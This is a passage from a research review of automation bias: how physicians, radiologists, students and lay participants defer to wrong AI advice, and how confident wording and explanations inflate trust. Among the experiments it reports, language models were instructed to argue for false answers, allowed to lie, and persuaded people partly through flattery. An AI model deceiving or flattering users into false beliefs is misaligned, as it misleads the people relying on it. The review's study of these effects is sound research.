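Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the conclusion about automation bias on different grounds. They argued that wrong information impairs diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A physician who reads a mistaken suggestion in a referral letter may also start looking for findings that fit it. If so, the trial measured how people reason from false premises, not an effect specific to AI.

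The trial does not rule this out. Every participant knew that the recommendations came from ChatGPT, and the researchers did not vary how confident the recommendations sounded. Comparing the two groups cannot show whether physicians who thought more highly of the model accepted more of its errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to the errors, but not whether the training helped.

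A further arm would settle the objection if its physicians received the same six recommendations, with the same three errors in the same words, but believed that another doctor wrote them. If they did as badly on the flawed cases as the ChatGPT group, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If they did better, the AI label itself would have added some harm. The choice of doctor would matter, since a physician may follow a senior consultant more readily than a peer. The arm would also need to be large. LUMS planned for 25 physicians per group and expected to detect a difference of 8 points, so a trial of that size could easily miss an effect of three or four points from the AI label.

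The Greek grading experiment made this comparison with schoolteachers. The closest comparison among physicians is the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, in which wrong advice did similar damage whether it was attributed to an AI or a radiologist. This supports the objection, though the X-ray advice in 2021 was much shorter than a chatbot's reasoning about a whole case.

Gaube and colleagues also suggested that physicians might rely on advice less if they received it only on request. In the Pakistan trial, physicians chose whether to consult the advice, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. This shows that optional advice can still mislead, but it doesn't refute the suggestion, because no group was given the advice unasked for comparison. A later trial in a similar format, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether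 a prompt to physicians could reduce the effect of such errors.

### Physicians who saw how their patients fared

A written case gives a physician no feedback, but in practice doctors see whether their patients recover and might notice over time that an AI's advice doesn't fit. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether this happens with physicians recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform.

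The physicians imagined treating a fictitious disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient healed. The classification was worthless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients healed. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% healed with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

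| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

After 60 outcomes, the physicians still thought the drug worked better in the patients whom the AI had called sensitive. In the first experiment, their rating of the drug was almost exactly right for the "low sensitivity" patients but too high for the "high sensitivity" patients. They had treated so many of the "high sensitivity" patients that they saw only about three go untreated, which left them little to compare with. Following the classification also made it look correct to any physician who counted recoveries without allowing for treatment. About 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients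 healed, compared with about 48% of the others, because more of the "high sensitivity" patients had received the drug.

That explanation does not work for the second experiment, in which 70% of both groups healed whatever the physician did. The difference between the two ratings was slightly larger, at about 20 points, and both ratings were far too high. The AI's advice can't fully explain the high ratings, because it predicted that one group would respond poorly. People tend to credit the treatment when most patients recover anyway, and physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly.

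How much the physicians should have learned is debatable. The disease was invented, so they had no prior knowledge to check the classification against, and 60 patients is a small sample. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, doctors learn to work within established classifications and to depart from them only for good reason. Starting with some trust in the AI and giving it up slowly could be sensible. The second experiment's ratings of a useless drug are harder to excuse, but ordinary mistakes about cause and effect contributed to them as much as the AI did.

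These experiments also lacked a group that saw the same classification from a human source. However, the same researchers had run an earlier version with ordinary internet users, without describing the classification as the work of an AI, and those participants made the same mistakes. The comparison is indirect, because both the participants and the description differed, but it gives Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu some support.

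Vinas and colleagues measured something close to perceived authority. In the first experiment, they asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI's classification had been, and the average answer was 3.65 out of 5. They had predicted that physicians who thought it more reliable would follow it more closely, but perceived reliability had no significant effect on how often physicians gave the drug or how differently they treated the two groups. Attitudes to AI in general made no significant difference either. Vinas and colleagues suggest that people may hold attitudes that they do not report. The physicians also gave their ratings at the end, when the outcomes could have changed their opinion. Still, if physicians accepted the AI's errors simply because they believed in it, we would expect a correlation, and the experiment did not show one.

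### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Physicians can also make the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without an AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI gave a probability for each abnormality. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

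The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they saw its predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI was not given.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the two sources of information correctly. Their model works in log odds, which lets independent pieces of evidence be added together:

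> final log odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

A person who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own reading (d), provided that the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to that reading. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. The radiologists showed automation neglect, because they gave their own reading about the right weight and the AI's evidence too little.

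They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI's prediction would triple those odds if it were independent, but it is largely based on the same shadow, so it should raise them by a factor of only 1.2, to 4.8 to 1, or 83%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice arrives at 12 to 1, or 92%. One who counts it twice but gives the AI half weight arrives at about 7 to 1, or 87%, which is still too high. So a person can give an AI too little weight in general and still move too far towards it in a particular case.

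This helps to explain why the predictions sometimes did harm. They improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure and gave a mid-range probability. The harm therefore came more from uncertain predictions than from confident ones. But confident predictions from a good model are usually right, so their average effect is weak evidence about the few that were wrong, and the claim about authority concerns those few.

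A low opinion of the AI does not explain why the radiologists neglected it. They had seen its track record and 50 examples of its output before they began, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Other radiologists have deferred far more to wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

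Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to predictions of every quality, whereas Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at the suggestions that were wrong. The form of the advice also differed. A probability of 60% leaves room for readers to add their own judgment, while a single category encourages them to simply agree or disagree. Dratsch and colleagues' readers had also just seen the system get ten cases right in a row, which could have raised its authority. But every reader saw the same ten, so the experiment can't show how many of the later errors they would have accepted without seeing those cases first.

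## People advised by a chatbot that is always wrong

A radiologist who makes an error by following an AI can argue that the AI is usually right, so following it is a good policy overall. Several research teams have built advisers that are almost always wrong to rule out this defence. People who follow such an adviser are not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but they may have had good reason to expect it to be reliable. How to interpret their behaviour therefore depends largely on whether they could have learned during the experiment that it was not.

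### Film questions and the disappearance of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people for their paper *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Few web pages mention these details, so a language model trained mostly on online text tends to invent an answer. The researchers used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash but never showed participants its name. The model was wrong almost every time, although nobody had instructed it to mislead.

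Participants could decline to answer any question, and the main outcome was how often they did. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined 36% of the questions and people who could consult it declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the same model. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

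The other three experiments added payment. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, the researchers reminded them of this rule at every question. The last column below is the remainder after the first two, and some rows do not total exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Study 3 | Declined | Right | Wrong |
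|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Chatbot, no payment | 2% | 11% | 88% |
| No chatbot, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Chatbot, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

The chatbot more than doubled the share of wrong answers. Some of the added wrong answers replaced "I don't know", and others replaced answers people would have got right on their own. On these averages, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the chatbot and about 36 cents with it.

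Payment made people more careful with the chatbot. They consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had also expected payment to make people decline questions more often, and a fluent answer on the screen to weaken that effect. No such interaction appeared in any of the three experiments. In Study 3, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without the chatbot and by 6 points with it, which is not a significant difference. The proportional changes fit the prediction even less well, because payment raised declining by just over a quarter without the chatbot and more than quadrupled it with the chatbot, though from a very low rate.

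In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries now do above search results. Without payment, the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%, and the share of right answers fell from 27% to 7%. So the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 for people without the chatbot and 75.9 for people with it. The first group got 28% of the questions right, so their average confidence was about right. The second group got 10% right, so their average confidence was about 66 points too high, even though they knew nothing about the chatbot.

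Most people seem to have copied the chatbot's answers. Marcoccia and colleagues recorded how often people asked for advice but not how often they adopted it, so this has to be inferred from their scores. A few of the stored answers were meant to be wrong but could be marked correct. One of the three turtle answers was green, which the researchers accepted, and one answer about a football kit was white with blue trim, when they accepted white. Someone who copied everything would therefore score between 6% and 11%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the kit answer. Unpaid participants with the chatbot scored between 7% and 11% in the three experiments.

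### Was it unreasonable to copy the answers?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That is true of the chatbot in the study, but participants could only judge by what they knew of chatbots in general, and better chatbots do well on these questions. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the question about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they answered most of the others correctly. By the researchers' list of accepted answers, GPT-5.5 got five of the six right, so a participant who copied it would have scored 83%, about three times what people scored alone.

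If the payment rule awards as much for a right answer as it deducts for a wrong one, participants gain on average by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure. Paid participants with the chatbot reported an average confidence of 73.5, so most of their answers were sensible given what they believed. Their beliefs were wrong, but they had no way to find out because nobody told them whether their answers were right.

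The experiments also do not show how much perceived authority contributed to the results. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the AI, that having an answer available may have made committing to one feel less risky, or that fluent wording may have ended their doubts early. They did not compare the chatbot with any other source. A stranger's guess on the screen would also have given people something to type, and without payment they lost nothing by being wrong.

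### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer uncritically. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Their participants solved seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

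Participants could consult GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random. On the others it gave the tempting wrong answer, with a short and confident explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

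The 80% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents before the chatbot gave the same answer counts as having followed it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the wrong answers did no harm on those puzzles, they lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult the chatbot.

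Although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it. Confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, but only about half of that increase was justified. People who happened to receive more wrong answers did not report significantly lower confidence.

Shaw and Nave's questionnaire about trust in AI serves as a measure of perceived authority. In the first experiment, people with higher trust consulted the chatbot more often, and their odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. The physicians who judged a worthless AI classification in the study by Vinas and colleagues showed no such correlation. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, but intelligence and trust were only weakly related, so trust was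 not just a sign of weaker reasoning. However, Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, and someone who had just relied on a chatbot might well have reported trusting it more. Across all their experiments, people with higher trust also had a larger gap between their results with right advice and with wrong advice. This would be expected if trusting people follow more of the chatbot's advice, whether right or wrong, in which case their trust helps them when the chatbot is right.

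In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the control group, and also followed slightly more of the right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because the payment and the feedback came together, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the improvement. The type of question may also have helped, since people who try harder can check a puzzle with arithmetic but cannot work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have not seen.

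### A chatbot with a track record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that varied what people knew about the chatbot's past performance, which neither earlier set of experiments did. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but many people are drawn to day 5. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", usually for about a minute, and could change their answers.

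The researchers instructed the advisor, a language model, to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, a helpful model always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In two of the four it agreed with what the participant had already said. The instructions warned everyone that the advisor might not always be correct.

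The clearest results come from Experiment 3, which had 420 students. For each student's fifth conversation, the researchers chose the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer in that conversation, so every figure in the table is an error acceptance rate. Some students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer as correct.

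| Students who accepted the false answer | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback, meaning they were told the correct answer after each conversation, learned to treat the two models very differently. Without feedback, the unhelpful model was at least as persuasive as the helpful one, even after it had given four wrong answers in a row. The ten-point difference between them was not statistically significant.

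In the earlier conversations without feedback, students noticed that something was off but did not hold the model's false claims against it afterwards. When the model disagreed with a student, it changed the student's mind 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

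### Earned authority and the fifth answer

The 67% deserves more attention than the 21%, because these students had watched a model get four answers right, and two in three of them then followed its wrong advice over a true belief they were almost certain of. Among students who received no feedback about the same good record, 38% did. Jones and colleagues do not report a test of this contrast, but with roughly 50 students in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback protected students from the bad model but made them more likely to accept a rare error from the good one.

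This is some of the best evidence so far that authority increases the harm done by an error, because the researchers assigned the track record at random and the false answer was the same for everyone who got the same question. It also fits poorly with one of the paper's main conclusions, that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, participants went with the model's answer in 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had any record, and in 90% of final-round ones, after a perfect record. The rise was not significant, but 83% left little room for improvement. In Experiment 3, trust had more room to rise because the students were so sure of themselves, and a visible good record seems to have increased their trust in the model.

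The 67% were probably not foolish to defer. Participants in these studies were overconfident, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The students with a helpful model had also just seen it correct two of their confident mistakes. Deferring to it a fifth time was reasonable under Raz's argument about track records, even though the model turned out to be wrong. The students had learned from feedback how good the model was, but had no feedback yet on the answer in front of them.

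In the table, whether authority appears to strengthen the effect of how an answer is presented depends on the scale. Among students with feedback, a good record multiplied acceptance by about three in conversations and by about four for bare hints. On the odds scale that the researchers used, the record and the format did not interact significantly. In percentage points, however, the good record added 46 points in conversation and only 19 for a hint. This does not show that authority also strengthens the effect of a confident tone. The hint flatly stated that an answer was correct, so it was as confident as anything the chatbot could write, but it gave no argument.

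People did worse when they were already unsure. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence about the fifth question, and the model argued for the truth half the time. With feedback, 61% still accepted the unhelpful model's answer after it had been wrong four times, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, 89% accepted it. When there are only two answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can pick the other answer. Four mistakes may be too few to justify doing that, but most participants still accepted the model's answer.

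### Human advisers and flattery

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants who played the advisor. Across all conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. Those figures include both true and false answers, as well as conversations in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start. The final conversations give a better idea of the harm, because when the advisor argued against a right answer, the model succeeded 63% of the time and the human 33%.

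Nobody told participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI. Most people who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI, but so did about half of those who talked to a person, and those who thought they were talking to an AI were no more likely to be persuaded. The result therefore shouldn't be read as deference to AI as such. The advisors differed more obviously in their messages. The model's were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisors were also ordinary participants, often arguing for an answer they had rejected themselves, so a physicist or a good teacher might have been much more persuasive.

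Only the model became more persuasive with a good record. In the final conversation, it persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time, while the human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues think people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. They also suggest that the human advisors lost the benefit of their good records by explaining correct answers poorly.

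To see what persuaded people, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label over 3,500 conversations for features such as analogies, mathematics and false statements. Flattery was the most consistent predictor of success. When the model flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. This is a correlation, and the model may flatter people who already seem willing to agree, although the analysis controlled for whether the participant's first message expressed disagreement. Explicit appeals to authority were rare, and were associated with failure only before the researchers accounted for the other features.

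### How far this carries over to ordinary use

Ordinary chatbots are right far more often than these. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. They probably do so at least as much, since they would have better reasons to accept an answer. But accepting the chatbot's answers would then do much less harm per question, and often some good.

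Rarer errors also make it harder to learn when to be careful. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then said how much they would pay to use it on a new task that would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would have been worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell much less than the evidence warranted. They were also too low at every failure rate, which looks more like underreliance than overreliance. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability.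 Choosing to use a tool also differs from accepting one of its answers.

Jones and colleagues' model was also instructed to defend a falsehood. A chatbot that makes a mistake without such instructions may back down when a user objects, which would warn the user. Even when instructed to defend a false position, the earlier model, GPT-4.5, sometimes abandoned it. It conceded the sourdough question in more than half of the conversations in which it had to argue for the wrong day. GPT-5 never conceded in the fourth experiment, which used fewer of the awkward questions. But nobody instructed Step 3.5 Flash to defend the claims it made up about films, and people copied those too.

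*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some evidence about naturally occurring errors, using 122 items on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's leading answers made people much more accurate on the items it got right. On the items it got wrong, where a human check would have been most valuable, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not and were not meaningfully more accurate than they were alone. Their accuracy on these items did not clearly fall either, so some of the adopted errors would probably have happened anyway.

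Trivia players did far better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 experienced players formed teams and competed in a quiz with AI teammates that made natural mistakes rather than scripted ones. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI suggestion 1.7% of the time and failed to adopt a right suggestion 3.9% of the time.

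The 1.7% excludes cases in which an AI reinforced an answer the team already had wrong. When one of the AIs repeated a team's wrong answer, the team passed up a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Still, these players were much harder to mislead than the students or the people answering film questions. They were good at the task, had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, could talk it over, and often saw two AIs disagree. They also found out quickly who had been right. When one AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence and the answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it. The tournament cannot show which of these advantages mattered most, and despite them, teams usually muted a weak AI later than they should have.

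Few people who ask a chatbot for advice have any of these advantages. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to spot an error, and the outcome may come late, have several possible causes or never become clear. In their own data, prior knowledge mattered a great deal. The model was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood among people who were 90% confident in their original answer, but only about one point more persuasive among those who were 50% confident.

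With a good model, the little feedback people get will mostly be reassuring. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong and the user eventually learns the truth about one answer in ten. The user will discover a mistake about once in every 200 questions, after seeing the chatbot proved right about 19 times. That experience resembles the helpful condition with feedback, in which two in three students accepted a false answer. Even regular feedback may not be enough if people see outcomes but aren't corrected, as with the physicians who watched 60 patients and still believed a worthless classification. A prompt to verify an answer could help, but only if the user had another source to check.

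## How wording and explanations make readers overestimate accuracy

People who cannot check a chatbot's answer against another source have to judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this by comparing readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Readers' confidence was a much poorer guide than the model's to which answers were right.

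### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues used three models that are now old. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. For the exam questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose (A, B, C or D). For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

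To measure readers' confidence, the researchers showed 122 people the questions with the model's answers and its usual explanations. Each person judged 40 answers, estimating how likely each one was to be right without seeing the model's probabilities.

Suppose a chatbot answers 20 questions. Its internal confidence is 90% on ten of them, and nine of those answers are right. On the other ten it is 50%, and five are right, so the model's calibration error is zero. A reader who sees 20 equally fluent paragraphs gives every answer an 85% chance of being right. Only 14 of the 20 (70%) are right, so the reader's calibration error is 15 points. The calibration gap, the difference between the reader's error and the model's, is also 15 points.

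Discrimination is how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the model's confidence is higher for the right one about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. The reader rated every answer the same and so scores 50%, the same as chance, which makes the discrimination gap 24 points. Lowering every rating to 70% would make this reader well calibrated, but they still couldn't tell which six answers were wrong.

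With real data, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into bands by confidence and averaged the error across the bands:

> calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − share right|)

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, usual explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 10 points | 26 points | 15 points |
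| GPT-3.5: discrimination | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 15 points | 29 points | 23 points |
| PaLM 2: discrimination | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini: calibration error | 14 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| GPT-4o mini: discrimination | 78% | 59% | 69% |

Readers who saw the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Those who thought they knew the subject did no better than the others. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mostly because readers were overconfident, but only about two points for GPT-4o mini.

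Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of the model's confidence, which made some sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones in the experiment. A reader who correctly judged the model's general accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about the same on both sets.

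### Longer explanations and matched wording

For another 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models present each answer in nine ways. Each version said that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The researchers varied the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers' confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure".

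Readers were also more confident in an answer with a long explanation than with a short one, and least confident when there was none. Long explanations were typically between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. The long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

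Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, interprets this as false authority, with readers taking length as a sign of expertise. That is plausible, but Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely each answer was to be right and did not ask how competent the model seemed. Readers may instead have treated a longer argument as more evidence.

The last column of the table gives estimates of what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. The researchers made these estimates from the existing data by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" with confidence of 65% or less and "sure" with confidence above 75%. They chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which makes the result look better than it should. But even when the results were averaged over all possible cut-offs, readers of GPT-3.5 did better than with the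 usual explanations. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less certain, and matching the wording to the model's confidence helped about as much.

Better-calibrated readers did not give better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording matched to the model's confidence helped readers recognize doubtful answers but didn't help them find better ones. It would probably have been more useful if readers had been able to say "I don't know" or ask a pharmacist.

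Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people like long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the text most likely to follow is an argument for it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) supports the first reason, since it traces overconfident wording to this kind of training and finds that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

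### Why a hedge can mislead in another language

Matching words to confidence works only if readers take the words as intended, which can depend on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages. Models seldom state their confidence in words unless asked, so the researchers prompted them to. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 42% in English. These differences broadly follow the habits of human speakers.

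The researchers then recruited 45 people who spoke English and Japanese, 45 who spoke English and French, and 45 who spoke English and German. Each participant saw 30 hard trivia questions in English and 30 in their other language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English at every level of stated confidence. They relied on strongly worded replies 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with an average of 66% in English across all the bilingual groups. French and German speakers relied on weakly and moderately worded replies about as often in their own languages as in English.

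The same phrase could be accurate in one language and misleading in another. Suppose English speakers say "I think" mainly when they have doubts, and are right 60% of the time when they say it, while Japanese speakers use the equivalent phrase out of politeness even when they are sure, and are right 85% of the time. If a model uses the phrase in both languages for answers with a 60% chance of being right, it is well calibrated for English readers, but Japanese readers will expect it to be right 85% of the time because other speakers are. Rathi and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, but their experiment did not test it.

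They also estimated the risk by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded replies by how often such replies were wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures don't measure how often people accepted wrong answers, because participants never saw an answer. The figures also leave out weakly worded replies, which made up most of GPT-4o's output in Japanese.

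A model can seem sure just by leaving out hedges. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on a plain statement, with no expression of confidence, even more than on a strongly worded one.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations help people notice wrong answers. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

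| Share of people who gave Theta's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Theta wrong | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

The explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants thought Theta justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7.

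The bottom row overstates Theta's influence because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The 80% in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment overstated their chatbot's influence in a similar way. The choice of questions also explains why people agreed with Theta's answers without explanations more often when those answers were wrong. On balance, the explanations helped slightly, raising the share of questions people got right from about 45% to 48%.

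Sources alone did better, at about 53%, and were the only addition that clearly reduced agreement with wrong answers. People clicked on them only about 28% of the time, but 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because a source contradicted it. These links were real and relevant, unlike some that chatbots provide.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found a similar pattern among 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. After seeing advice from GPT-4o, they could divide the points again. The advice was right 73% of the time, and some students, chosen at random, also saw reasons for it.

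The explanations raised the probability students gave to the correct diagnosis by 6.3 points (from 87.4% to 93.7%) when the advice was right, and lowered it by 4.9 points (from 14.3% to 9.4%) when the advice was wrong. (The abstract of an undated draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points, but its results table gives 6.3 and 4.9.) Because the advice was usually right, the explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 points on average. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would reduce accuracy on average only if an AI was right less than about 44% of the time.

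The wrong advice mainly harmed students who had been right to begin with. Before they saw it, they gave the correct diagnosis a probability of about 80%. Afterwards, they gave it 36% if the advice came without an explanation and 21% if it came with one. Most of the drop came from the advice itself, and the explanation added to it.

Khanna and colleagues contrast this with research by Graeber, Roth and Schesch on explanations that people give one another. Those explanations help the truth spread, largely because people who are right tend to give richer explanations. A model can explain a wrong answer as fully as a right one, so readers lose a cue that works fairly well with people.

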